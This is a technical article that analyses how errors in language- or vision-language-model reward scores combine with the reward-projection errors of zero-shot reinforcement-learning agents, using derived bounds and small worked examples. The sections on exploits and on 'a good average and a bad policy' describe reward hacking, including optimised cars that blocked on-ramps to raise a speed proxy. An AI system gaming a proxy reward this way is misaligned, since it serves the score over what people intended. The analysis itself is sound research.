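# How Reward Errors Compound When Language or Vision-Language Models Instruct Zero-Shot Agents

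## From a written instruction to a policy without training

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to build agents that can take up a new task without further training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in, and the agent improves by trial and error until it collects a high total. It must train again for each new reward function. A zero-shot agent instead goes through one long training phase without any task reward, and can later turn whatever reward function a user supplies into behaviour with a short calculation. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) requires such an agent to produce a good policy immediately, with no planning or learning after it receives the reward function. Many researchers call these agents behavioural foundation models.

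The user still has to supply the reward function, which is hard. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLZero* that people often cannot predict what behaviour a given reward function will produce. A sentence in plain English is easier to write, and language models and vision-language models (which process text together with images) can turn one into numbers. Combined with a zero-shot agent, such a model can turn an instruction into behaviour without any training for that task. However, the model's numbers only approximate what the person meant, and the agent acts on a simplified copy of those numbers. The errors from these two steps might add up, or the simplification might filter out some of the model's mistakes. Most experiments so far measure only one of the two errors.

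A state $s$ describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For a simulated humanoid, it might list the position and velocity of every joint. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The best policy for a reward function is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

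Suppose a person types "kneel" to a simulated humanoid. The intended reward, $r$, is the function that would express what the person wants, but nobody has written it down. A scorer, which is a language or vision-language model or the code it writes, assigns each state a number for that instruction. These numbers make up the scored reward, $\hat r$, which serves as a proxy for $r$. The agent cannot represent every possible reward function, so it uses the reconstructed reward, $\tilde r$, which is the closest approximation of $\hat r$ that its learned features can express.

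### Step 1: the scorer turns "kneel" into numbers

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple method called VLM-RM. They render the state as an image, give the image and a sentence to a vision-language model, and use the number it returns as the reward. For kneeling, the sentence was "a humanoid robot kneeling".

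Their model was CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, which consists of two neural networks. The text encoder maps a sentence to a list of numbers, its embedding, and the image encoder maps a picture to a list of the same length. Training uses pictures with captions. It pulls the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards the angle between the embedding of a sentence and that of a picture gives a rough measure of how well they match, even for a sentence and a picture that never occurred in the training data. The reward is the cosine of that angle:

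$$\hat r(s)=\frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\mathrm{img}(s))}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\|\;\|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(\mathrm{img}(s))\|}$$

Here $l$ is the instruction, $\mathrm{img}(s)$ is the picture of state $s$, and $\mathrm{CLIP}_L$ and $\mathrm{CLIP}_I$ are the text and image encoders. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The instruction needs encoding only once, and each state requires one pass through the image encoder.

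This kind of cosine measures how well the whole image matches the whole caption, not specifically whether the knees are on the ground. The words "a humanoid robot" match every frame the simulator renders. Camera angle, lighting and floor texture also affect the image embedding, and therefore the reward.

Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a variant with a second sentence, a baseline prompt that describes the scene in its neutral state. For the humanoid the baseline is just "a humanoid robot". Write $\mathbf g$ for the embedding of the goal sentence, $\mathbf b$ for that of the baseline and $\mathbf x$ for that of the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the straight line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$. The reward becomes

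$$\hat r(s)=1-\tfrac12\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf x+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf x-\mathbf g\right\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf x$ is the point on the line nearest to $\mathbf x$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the projection applies. With $\alpha=0$ the formula reduces to $1-\tfrac12\|\mathbf x-\mathbf g\|^2$, which for vectors of length 1 equals $\mathbf x\cdot\mathbf g$, the plain cosine again. With $\alpha=1$ only the position along the line counts, and everything about the picture that has nothing to do with the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling" drops out. The direction from $\mathbf b$ to $\mathbf g$ may miss something that matters, though, so the experimenters tuned $\alpha$ and found that most intermediate values beat both extremes. The price is a second sentence that someone has to choose, and the choice changes the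 scores.

CLIP belongs to a family of scorers that compare embeddings. A recent one, *Reward-Zero* (2026), compares an embedding of the task with an embedding of the agent's experience and uses the result as a running signal of progress toward completing the task. Two other kinds of scorer work differently.

A generative vision-language model, which answers in text, can act as a judge. A program gives it the instruction and one or more frames, asks for a score out of ten or a yes or no, and converts the answer into a number. The general form of VLM-RM allows this through an optional context text, although the experiments used CLIP.

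A language model can also write the reward function as code. For "kneel" it might write a few lines that reward a low pelvis, an upright torso and contact between knees and floor. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) uses a language model to help design rewards, and its tests include twenty manipulation tasks for a simulated robot hand. Engineers usually train a policy on the reward code, but *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) passes it to a pretrained humanoid agent instead. Its reward programs are divided into stages, each with its own reward and end condition, so a program can withhold the reward for lifting a box until the robot has walked up to it. Code is exact about the variables it reads, and its errors come from the choice of variables and weights. A reward for a low pelvis and knees on the floor, with no term for the torso, would score a robot on all fours as highly as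 one kneeling upright.

### Step 2: an agent with a policy for every task vector

The agent's training is over before anyone types "kneel". It rests on a fact about discounted totals. For a policy $\pi$, the successor measure says how much discounted time the agent will spend in each set of states $X$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_{t+1}\in X\mid s,a,\pi)$$

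The expected discounted reward, written $Q$, is then the discounted time the policy spends in each state, multiplied by the reward there and summed over all states. The successor measure $M^\pi$ fully describes how the policy moves through the world, and the task enters only through the reward. An agent that knew $M^\pi$ could therefore immediately compute how well $\pi$ does at kneeling or any other task, given its reward. However, a continuous world has infinitely many states, so no table can hold $M^\pi$. The user also wants the best policy for the reward, and finding it takes more than evaluating one given policy.

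Successor features deal with the size of the state space by summarising each state in a short list of $d$ numbers, its features $\varphi(s)$. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sums of those numbers along its path:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\varphi(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s,a,\pi\Big]$$

If a reward function is a weighted sum of the features, $\varphi(s)^\top z$ with weights $z$, then its expected total is $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top z$, which takes one dot product to compute instead of a sum over states.

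Universal successor features, which Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2018, deal with the search for the best policy. They tie policies and rewards together through the same list $z$, the task vector. For every $z$ there is a policy

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\,\psi(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

which picks the action with the highest expected total for the reward $\varphi^\top z$. During pretraining the algorithm draws task vectors at random, treats each as if it were a real task, and improves $\psi$ and the policy together on stored experience. Each draw is a made-up task such as "0.3 of feature 1 minus 1.2 of feature 2". No draw carries the name of kneeling, but if some weighting of the features is high in kneeling states and low elsewhere, the agent has in effect practised it. In continuous action spaces, where nobody can compute the maximum exactly, a separate policy network learns to approximate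 it.

The features themselves have to come from somewhere, and in this scheme another algorithm supplies them. Touati and colleagues tried ten, from random networks to functions that vary slowly along the paths the agent can take. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed, remove the need for a separate choice. They learn two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product approximates the successor measure directly:

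$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. The forward function $F$ summarises where the agent will go from its current state under policy $\pi_z$, and the backward function $B$ summarises how a state can be reached.

Training needs no rewards. The algorithm takes a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, an unrelated stored state $s^+$ and a random $z$. The discounted time that $\pi_z$ will spend at $s^+$, counted from $s$, should equal $\gamma$ times the time counted from $s'$, plus a contribution if $s'$ is $s^+$. The algorithm reduces the difference between the two sides. This is circular because $F$ describes policies that $F$ also defines, so the solution is a fixed point that training may not reach. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026)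 proposes a simpler one-step version, which fits the two functions to the actions recorded in the data and derives the policies afterwards.

If the factorisation were exact, $\pi_z$ would be optimal for any reward function, given the right $z$, whereas successor features cover only weighted sums of $\varphi$. Touati and colleagues note that the difference is smaller than it looks, because an exact factorisation in a continuous world needs infinitely many dimensions. With $d$ dimensions, the policies are exactly optimal only for weighted sums of the components of $B$. Both methods therefore have a feature span, the set of all reward functions that a weighted sum of the features can express, and its dimension is at most $d$. Touati and colleagues used $d = 50$ in most of their tests.

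Current systems add to this core. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo, a humanoid agent, with forward-backward representations and a penalty that draws its policies towards recorded human motion. Xu and colleagues extended a humanoid agent of the same type so that its functions also take the position and movement of objects as input. An agent that observes only its own body cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only in where a box should end up.

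### Step 3: from scores to a task vector

Task inference connects the scorer to the zero-shot agent. The system runs the scorer on each state in a stored sample $s_1,\dots,s_n$, called the inference dataset, and computes a task vector $z$ from the scores. For the instruction "kneel", a CLIP scorer takes $n$ images and returns $n$ cosine similarities. The agent then runs the policy $\pi_z$ without using the scores again. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 reward samples per task, with rewards from the benchmark rather than a model.

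With successor features the calculation is a least-squares regression. It finds the weights that bring $\varphi^\top z$ as close as possible to the scores:

$$z=\arg\min_z\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat r(s)-\varphi(s)^\top z)^2\big]=\mathbb E[\varphi\varphi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\varphi\,\hat r]$$

With forward-backward representations it is an average of the backward features, weighted by the scores:

$$z=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[\hat r(s)B(s)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat r(s_i)B(s_i)$$

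States with high scores pull $z$ towards their own $B$. If only one state $s$ has a reward, $z$ is $B(s)$, which is how these agents accept a target pose. The length of $z$ does not matter to an ideal agent, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and Meta Motivo normalises $z$.

The two formulas are more alike than they look. Touati and colleagues show that $F$ gives the successor features of $\varphi=C^{-1}B$, where $C=\mathbb E_\rho[BB^\top]$ is the matrix of average products of the backward features. Put this $\varphi$ into the regression formula. The first factor becomes $(C^{-1}CC^{-1})^{-1}=C$, the second becomes $C^{-1}\,\mathbb E_\rho[B\hat r]$, and their product is $\mathbb E_\rho[B\hat r]$, the weighted average. Either way the policy aims at the same kind of object,

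$$\tilde r(s)=\varphi(s)^\top z,$$

the least-squares projection of the scored reward onto the feature span. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, describes the whole test-time step as a linear projection of this sort and calls its restriction to a linear subspace of rewards a fundamental limit of the approach.

The weighted average and least squares have different data requirements. The weighted average is right only if the states come from $\rho$, the distribution on which the agent learned $F$ and $B$. Suppose the scores equal $B(s)^\top w$ exactly, but the states come from another distribution with product matrix $C'$. The average is then $C'w$ instead of $Cw$, and the agent runs the policy for a different task even though every score was perfect. Touati and Ollivier correct this by multiplying the average by $C\,C'^{-1}$, which requires saving $C$ from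 training but not the training data. Least squares already includes the inverse, so it recovers an expressible reward from any sample varied enough to make the matrix invertible. For a reward outside the span, the sample still determines where the fit is good, because the regression minimises the average error over the sample. Ollivier notes that anyone who keeps the training distribution can compute $\mathbb E[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ in advance, and then only has to estimate the correlation between scores and features.

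A vision-language scorer needs an image of every state in the inference dataset, either stored in advance or rendered from the joint positions. A single frame also doesn't show velocity, which hardly matters for "kneel" but matters a good deal for "run". Reward code needs no images and can use velocity, because it reads the state directly. Xu and colleagues take a fixed bank of states from the agent's training experience and compute $B$ once for each, so for a new reward they only have to run its code over the bank. They also change the weights from $\hat r$ to a quantity proportional to $\hat r\exp(\beta\hat r)$, which shifts the average towards the states with the highest scores. Because their rewards can depend on the current situation, they recompute the task vector at every control step.

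A small example shows how the span of the features affects the policy. Touati and Ollivier consider a ring of positions on which an agent can step left, step right or stay, and show that two features, a sine and a cosine of the position, are enough to reach any single target. Suppose the ring has twelve positions and the reward is 1 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere. The projection onto the two features is $\tfrac16\cos(2\pi(s-3)/12)$. This approximates the reward poorly, since it peaks at one sixth instead of 1 and is negative on the far side of the ring. But the peak is at position 3, and the projected reward rises along the shortest path there from every other position, so the policy is exactly right. Now add a second reward of 1 at position 9, directly opposite. The two cosines cancel, so $z$ is zero and every action has the same estimated value. The scores were correct in both cases, but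 the second reward function was lost because, as Touati and Ollivier put it, a reward uncorrelated with $B$ counts as zero.

### Where errors enter

The chain for "kneel" thus has three links, and an error can enter at each.

The scorer may misjudge how well a state matches the instruction. It may give crouching nearly the same score as kneeling, or give a real kneel a low score because the camera is behind the robot. A false positive is a high score for a state in which the robot has not carried out the instruction. The instruction may also be too short to specify what the person wanted, such as whether to kneel on one knee or two, and then even a flawless scorer cannot determine which pose should score higher.

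The projection discards any part of the scored reward that lies outside the feature span. Estimating it from a finite or unrepresentative inference dataset adds further error. Rare rewards also make the regression hard. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) describes settings in which fewer than 1% of transitions carry any reward, so almost all the regression targets are zero. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that least squares does not constrain the order of the rewards, so a fit with a small average error can rank a poor state above a good one.

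The pretrained policy may fall short of the best one for the reconstructed reward $\tilde r$, because one network has to cover infinitely many task vectors after training on limited data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, shows that forward-backward agents trained on small or uniform datasets overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that such agents tend to collapse to a few policies when data coverage is poor. An agent with this problem may fall over even when given an excellent task vector for kneeling. Jeen also distinguishes two errors that look the same to an observer. Noise in the input to $B$ makes the agent misidentify the task, while noise in the input to $F$ and the policy makes it misidentify its state.

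Theoretical work on zero-shot agents usually starts after the instruction has been turned into a reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) splits the total error into inference, reward and approximation components. The reward component is the loss from encoding the reward in the agent's features, and it arises even when the true reward function is available. The split does not include any mismatch between the written instruction and the reward scores derived from it.

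### Exploits and wrong selections

People who worry about model-written rewards usually worry about exploits, where optimisation finds an error in the scorer and produces behaviour with a high scored reward but a low intended reward. Sikchi and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid vision-language rewards, which they say "can be hacked". Their system instead generates a video of the instructed behaviour and has a zero-shot agent imitate it.

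An agent can exploit reward errors only through a feedback loop. In the training procedure of Rocamonde and colleagues, the agent acts, CLIP scores the resulting images, the algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores, and the adjusted policy reaches new states for CLIP to score. If CLIP mistakenly gives an odd posture a high score, the agent may come across that posture, and each later update then makes it more common. Over enough rounds, the search can reach errors that no one would have found by looking at ordinary states.

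With a zero-shot agent, information passes only from the scorer to the agent. The scorer rates a fixed set of states once, the formula returns a task vector $z$, and the agent runs a policy whose training ended before the instruction existed. The scorer never rates states outside the inference dataset, so any errors it would make there have no effect. Errors on the states it does rate can shift $z$, so that the agent runs the policy for a neighbouring task.

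How far $z$ shifts depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stored states show kneeling, and the scorer gives 1 to all of them but also to 1% of the other 9,900. That makes 99 false positives, nearly as many as the true positives. If they fall at random, the scored reward is on average $0.99\,r+0.01$, which is the intended reward rescaled and shifted by a constant, so the best policy is the same. If all 99 are crouching states, their features point in a common direction, and the task vector ends up between kneeling and crouching. A scorer's overall accuracy is therefore a rather poor guide to what a zero-shot agent will do with its scores. Systematic confusions matter much more than scattered ones, and the most important factor is whether the agent's features can express the confusion.

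A wrong selection can still look like an exploit. The pretrained policy optimises the reconstructed reward $\tilde r$, so if $\tilde r$ is highest for crouching, the agent will crouch competently and the scorer will rate it highly. Scoring the finished behaviour again helps to separate the two cases, because an exploit has a high scored reward by definition, while a wrong selection may score poorly, for instance when the projection fails to preserve the task. This check can reveal a fault in the reconstruction or the policy, but not in the scorer.

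This protection holds only if nobody searches at test time. An engineer who tries many task vectors and keeps the one whose behaviour scores best is again optimizing against the score, though over a smaller search space. Xu and colleagues do something similar by having a language model revise its reward programs after each round of simulated attempts. A separate verifier judges the attempts, and it stays fixed so that the language model cannot make a task easier by rewriting the test. The search then optimizes against the verifier, whose criteria come from an automatic reading of the same instruction.

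## What the mathematics says about stacked reward errors

A zero-shot agent acts on the reconstructed reward $\tilde r$, while the person who typed the instruction judges the result by the intended reward $r$. The scored reward $\hat r$ is an intermediate step between the two, so the total error has two parts. Let $e_1$ be the largest gap between the scored and intended rewards in any state, and $e_2$ the largest gap between the reconstructed and scored rewards. The reconstructed reward then differs from the intended one by at most $\delta=e_1+e_2$ in every state. How much intended reward the agent loses depends on how the errors change its choice of policy, and sometimes they don't change it at all.

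### The worst case

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) bounds how much an agent can lose when a reward lies outside its feature span. The argument also covers a reward that has been approximated twice. Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$. If $\tilde r$ differs from $r$ by at most $\delta$ at each step, then replacing $r$ with $\tilde r$ changes the value of any fixed policy by at most $\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

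Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the intended reward and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy for the reconstructed one. Then

$$V_r(\pi^*)\;\le\;V_{\tilde r}(\pi^*)+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V_{\tilde r}(\tilde\pi)+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V_r(\tilde\pi)+\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first and last steps each swap the reward, at a cost of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The middle step holds because $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for $\tilde r$. The factor 2 appears because the reconstructed reward can undervalue the right policy and overvalue the wrong one at the same time. If the agent's actual policy $\pi_z$ also falls short of $\tilde\pi$ by up to $e_3$, measured in value under $\tilde r$, the full bound is

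$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_z)\;\le\;\frac{2(e_1+e_2)}{1-\gamma}+e_3.$$

With a discount factor of 0.98, the fraction $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy can collect at most 50. A combined reward error of 0.1 can reduce the return by up to 10, a fifth of the maximum. At an error of 0.5, the bound reaches 50 and no longer rules out any possible loss.

No tighter bound is possible from $e_1$ and $e_2$ alone. Take two states in which the agent can stay forever, with intended rewards $2\delta$ and 0, and a single feature that has the same value in both. The scorer lowers the first reward by $e_1$ and raises the second by $e_1$. Least squares then replaces both scores with their average, $\delta$, which moves each score a further $e_2$ in the same direction as the scorer's error. Both states now have the same fitted reward, so the agent may settle in the second, where it loses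 exactly $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

The last term, $e_3$, comes from pretraining. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, bound the shortfall by the largest error in the learned successor features, multiplied by three times the length of the task vector and divided by $1-\gamma$. They also give an example in which this error dominates, where they trained the same type of agent to control a simulated walker, once from joint positions and once from camera images. On a standing task, the reward estimates of both versions rose with the rewards they actually collected. The image-based agent had more or less identified the task, but it estimated long-run values less accurately, so it was less able to tell which behaviour would accomplish the task, and it performed worse.

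Better features do not necessarily reduce the total error. Di Ventura and colleagues computed the error terms of several zero-shot methods in a 104-state grid world, small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. The methods had comparable total errors, and each reduced one source of error but increased another.

The errors add in this bound because it covers the worst case, where both have the same sign in the same state and the agent spends all its time there. Real errors often partly cancel, or fall in states that neither policy visits. The bound also grows with harmless errors. If every score is 0.2 too high, the bound rises by 20, although the differences in return between policies do not change. A sharper version replaces $2\delta$ with the highest value of $\tilde r-r$ minus the lowest, which is zero for a constant shift. Both versions are hard to apply in practice because a good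 least-squares fit keeps the average squared error over the inference dataset small, but does not guarantee that $e_2$ is small in every state.

### What least squares keeps and what it removes

Write $e=\hat r-r$ for the scorer's error in each state, and $\Pi$ for the least-squares projection onto the feature span. Projection is linear, so the agent receives

$$\tilde r=\Pi\hat r=\Pi r+\Pi e.$$

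The scorer's error splits into a part inside the span of the features and a part orthogonal to it, whose average product with every feature over the dataset is zero. The first part goes through unchanged and the second disappears. A confusion between kneeling and crouching, for example, therefore goes through only to the extent that the features can express it.

The difference between the reconstructed and the intended reward is then $\Pi e-(r-\Pi r)$. The first term comes from the scorer and the second from the limits of the features. They are orthogonal, so their mean squares add like the short sides of a right triangle:

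$$\mathbb E[(\tilde r-r)^2]=\mathbb E[(\Pi e)^2]+\mathbb E[(r-\Pi r)^2].$$

On average over the dataset, the two errors neither amplify nor cancel each other, though in a single state they can do either. The additive bound is also loose because it counts the orthogonal part of the scorer's error twice, once in $e_1$ as a wrong score and again in $e_2$ as a failure to reproduce that wrong score, even though none of it remains in the final reward.

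How much of an error the fit keeps depends on the error's pattern. In a regression with $d$ features and $n$ samples, changing one state's score by 1 changes the fit at that state by $d/n$, averaged over the sample. With 50 features and 10,000 samples that is 0.005, so an isolated false positive has almost no effect. But if the 99 crouching false positives in the earlier example have nearly identical features, together they raise the reconstructed reward for crouching by about $99\times0.005$, or roughly one half. For independent random noise, the fit keeps a fraction $d/n$ of the mean square, here about 0.5%.

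Whether an error is orthogonal also depends on the dataset. Ollivier measures errors under the distribution of the training data, because weighting every conceivable state equally would include many irrelevant or unrealistic ones. An error that had vanished may reappear with a different inference dataset. The analysis also assumes that the task vector is a linear function of the scores, so it does not cover the exponential weighting that Xu and colleagues use, which gives high false positives disproportionate weight.

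### Three states

A small example shows that the two errors can reverse each other's effects. The agent can choose to stay in one of three states: standing, fallen or kneeling. Their features are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the inference dataset weights them equally. The person wants the agent to kneel, so the intended reward is $(0,0,1)$, in the same order.

With only two features, the agent cannot represent this reward. In any reward it can express, the value for kneeling is 0.6 times the value for standing plus 0.8 times the value for fallen, so kneeling cannot have a reward of its own. Least squares finds the nearest compromise:

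| Scores | Reconstruction | Highest score | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.30, 0.40, 0.50) | kneeling | kneeling |
| (0, 0.6, 0.7) | (0.066, 0.688, 0.59) | kneeling | fallen |
| (0.60, 0.65, 0.60) | (0.516, 0.538, 0.74) | fallen | kneeling |

The perfect scores in the first row produce a poor reconstruction but the right behaviour. Kneeling's lead over fallen shrinks from 1 to 0.10, but the agent only has to identify the best state.

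In the second row, the scorer also rates kneeling 0.1 higher than fallen, but it gives a fallen robot a score of 0.6. The reconstruction raises fallen by 0.088 and lowers kneeling by 0.11, so fallen now scores higher. The agent therefore lies on the floor and, with a discount factor of 0.98, loses all 50 points of value.

In the third row, the scorer wrongly rates fallen slightly above kneeling, but the reconstruction lowers fallen by 0.112 and raises kneeling by 0.14. This second error corrects the ranking, so the agent kneels and the loss is zero.

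The lead of kneeling over fallen in the reconstruction explains both reversals. In terms of the scores, it equals

$$0.54\,\hat r(\text{standing})+0.10\,\hat r(\text{kneeling})-0.28\,\hat r(\text{fallen}).$$

The score for standing counts more than five times as much as the score for kneeling. In the second row, standing scores 0, so it doesn't help with kneeling. In the third row, standing scores 0.60, a large error that happens to help.

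The additive bound does not distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. It allows a loss of 71 in the second row and 79 in the third, where the actual loss is zero. Testing the scorer alone would do no better. On a test of which state scores highest, the scorer passes in the case where the robot ends up on the floor and fails in the case where the robot kneels.

### Constant offsets in the scores

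Cosine scores usually contain a large constant part, because the words "a humanoid robot" match every frame, whatever the robot is doing.

In an exact model, adding a constant $c$ to all scores doesn't change which policy is best. Di Ventura and colleagues note that the successor measure of every policy has the same total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent is always in some state. The constant therefore adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy.

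With a limited set of features, the effect of a constant offset depends on how well the features can express a constant function. If they can express it exactly, the offset stays constant and changes no ranking. If constants are orthogonal to the features, as with the sine and cosine on the ring in Touati and Ollivier's example, the offset disappears. In general, though, the features can express a constant only approximately, and the offset then favors some states over others. With the three-state features, a constant reward of 1 reconstructs to $(0.88, 0.84, 1.20)$, so raising all the scores equally makes kneeling look better.

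A constant offset in the scores can help or harm. In the second row of the table, adding 0.3 to every score changes the reconstruction to about $(0.33, 0.94, 0.95)$, and the agent kneels after all. The lucky cancellation in the third row also comes entirely from the offset. Subtracting 0.60 from those scores leaves $(0, 0.05, 0)$, which sends the agent to the floor. But if the instruction is "stand" and the scorer correctly returns $(0.22, 0.20, 0.20)$, the reconstruction is about $(0.19, 0.16, 0.25)$, and the agent kneels instead because the offset is ten times as large as the signal.

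Subtracting the average score first (centring) fixes "stand" but breaks "kneel", which worked without it. After subtracting their average of one third, the perfect scores $(0,0,1)$ for "kneel" reconstruct to about $(0.01, 0.12, 0.10)$, so fallen scores highest. In general, centring is safe only when the features can express a constant or are orthogonal to it.

Imperfect training adds a second problem. With forward-backward representations, an offset $c$ adds $c\,\mathbb E_\rho[B]$ to the task vector. The estimated value of an action then includes $c\,F(s,a,z)^\top\mathbb E_\rho[B]$, which is $c$ times the model's estimate of the total discounted time. This estimate should be the same for all actions, but in a trained network it will vary somewhat. With an offset of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.98, overestimating the total by 5% for one action raises that action's estimated value by $0.2\times50\times0.05=0.5$.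 If the scores differ by only 0.02 between right and wrong states, good behaviour can gain at most $0.02\times50=1$, so the error is half the maximum gain.

Many agents, including those in Tu and colleagues' experiments, also normalise the task vector, so that only its direction counts. The offset adds the same component to every task vector, which pulls them all towards one direction. In the three-state example, the task vectors for "stand" and "fall over" are 126 degrees apart without an offset. With a signal of 0.02 and an offset of 0.2, they are 6 degrees apart. A policy network trained only on random directions would have to switch between standing and lying down within those 6 degrees. Without normalisation, the offset makes the task vector for "stand" about fifteen times longer, and Sun and colleagues' bound on the policy's own error grows in proportion to that length.

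### When a wrong reward costs nothing

Tu and colleagues prove a bound that takes the agent's behaviour into account as well as the reward error. Let $\Delta r=\tilde r-r$, and let $\Delta M$ be the difference between the successor measures of two policies: the best one for the reconstructed reward and the best one for the original reward. Then

$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\|\Delta M\|_1\,\|\Delta r\|_\infty.$$

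Here $\|\Delta r\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error in any state. The term $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is the absolute difference in the discounted time the two policies spend in each state, summed over all states, for the starting state where that sum is largest.

The proof is short. The loss is the original reward multiplied by the difference in time spent, summed over states, or $-\langle\Delta M,r\rangle$. Substituting $r=\tilde r-\Delta r$ gives

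$$-\langle\Delta M,r\rangle=\langle\Delta M,\Delta r\rangle-\langle\Delta M,\tilde r\rangle.$$

The last product is the advantage of $\tilde\pi$ over $\pi^*$ under the reconstructed reward. Because $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for that reward, this advantage cannot be negative, and dropping it leaves an upper bound. The remaining product is at most the total difference in time multiplied by the largest reward error.

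The additive bound is the worst case of this result. Each successor measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so two policies that never visit the same states differ by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.98. If they spend 90% of their discounted time in the same way, the difference falls to 10.

The right side is zero if the reward is exact or if both policies spend their time in the same way. The ring with a single target meets only the second condition, since the agent takes the shortest path despite a poor reconstruction. Fitting by least squares addresses only the first condition. When it cannot reach zero error, it does not distinguish leftover errors that change the behaviour from those that do not.

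The second condition is harder to target directly because $\Delta M$ depends on the best policy for the original reward, and the goal is to find that policy. Tu and colleagues instead try to keep high-reward states ranked above low-reward ones in the reconstruction. They describe the link between preserving this ranking and preserving behaviour as an empirical observation, not a theorem.

The theorem still holds when a language or vision-language model supplies the scores, provided that $r$ stands for the intended reward and $\Delta r$ includes both errors. The substitute is less reliable here because it can only preserve the scorer's ranking. In the second row of the three-state table, it would help by putting kneeling back on top, but in the third row it would restore the scorer's mistake and send the agent to the floor. Better reconstruction therefore helps when the scorer ranks the important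 states correctly.

### A good average and a bad policy

Researchers often judge a scorer by its average error or its correlation with human labels on a dataset. Both measures average over the states in the data, but a policy chooses which states to visit. If a scorer is correct on 9,999 of 10,000 equally common states and off by 1 on the last, its average error is 0.0001. A policy that reaches that last state and stays there receives a reward that is off by 1 at every step.

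*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this gap. A proxy reward counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's tests, a few autonomous cars help manage traffic among human drivers. The true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic. When optimised for the proxy, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

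Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five settings they tested, which included insulin dosing and training a language model on a learned reward. The proxy correlated with the true reward before optimisation, but the optimised policy earned less true reward than the base policy. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base policy's behaviour raised the true reward above the base level in every setting, once they had tuned the penalty's strength.

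The underlying mathematics fits in a few lines. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the data, and call the proxy $U$, the true reward $T$ and their correlation $\kappa$. Then

$$T=\kappa U+\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;W,$$

where $W$ is the part of the true reward that the proxy knows nothing about. It also has standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $U$. A policy can raise its average $U$ and still end up where $W$ is very low. How low depends on how far its visits depart from the data. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures this departure: it is 0 if the policy visits states in the same proportions as the data, and 99 if it spreads its time evenly over just 1% of the data. The worst possible average of $T$ under the policy is

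$$\kappa\,\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[U]^2}.$$

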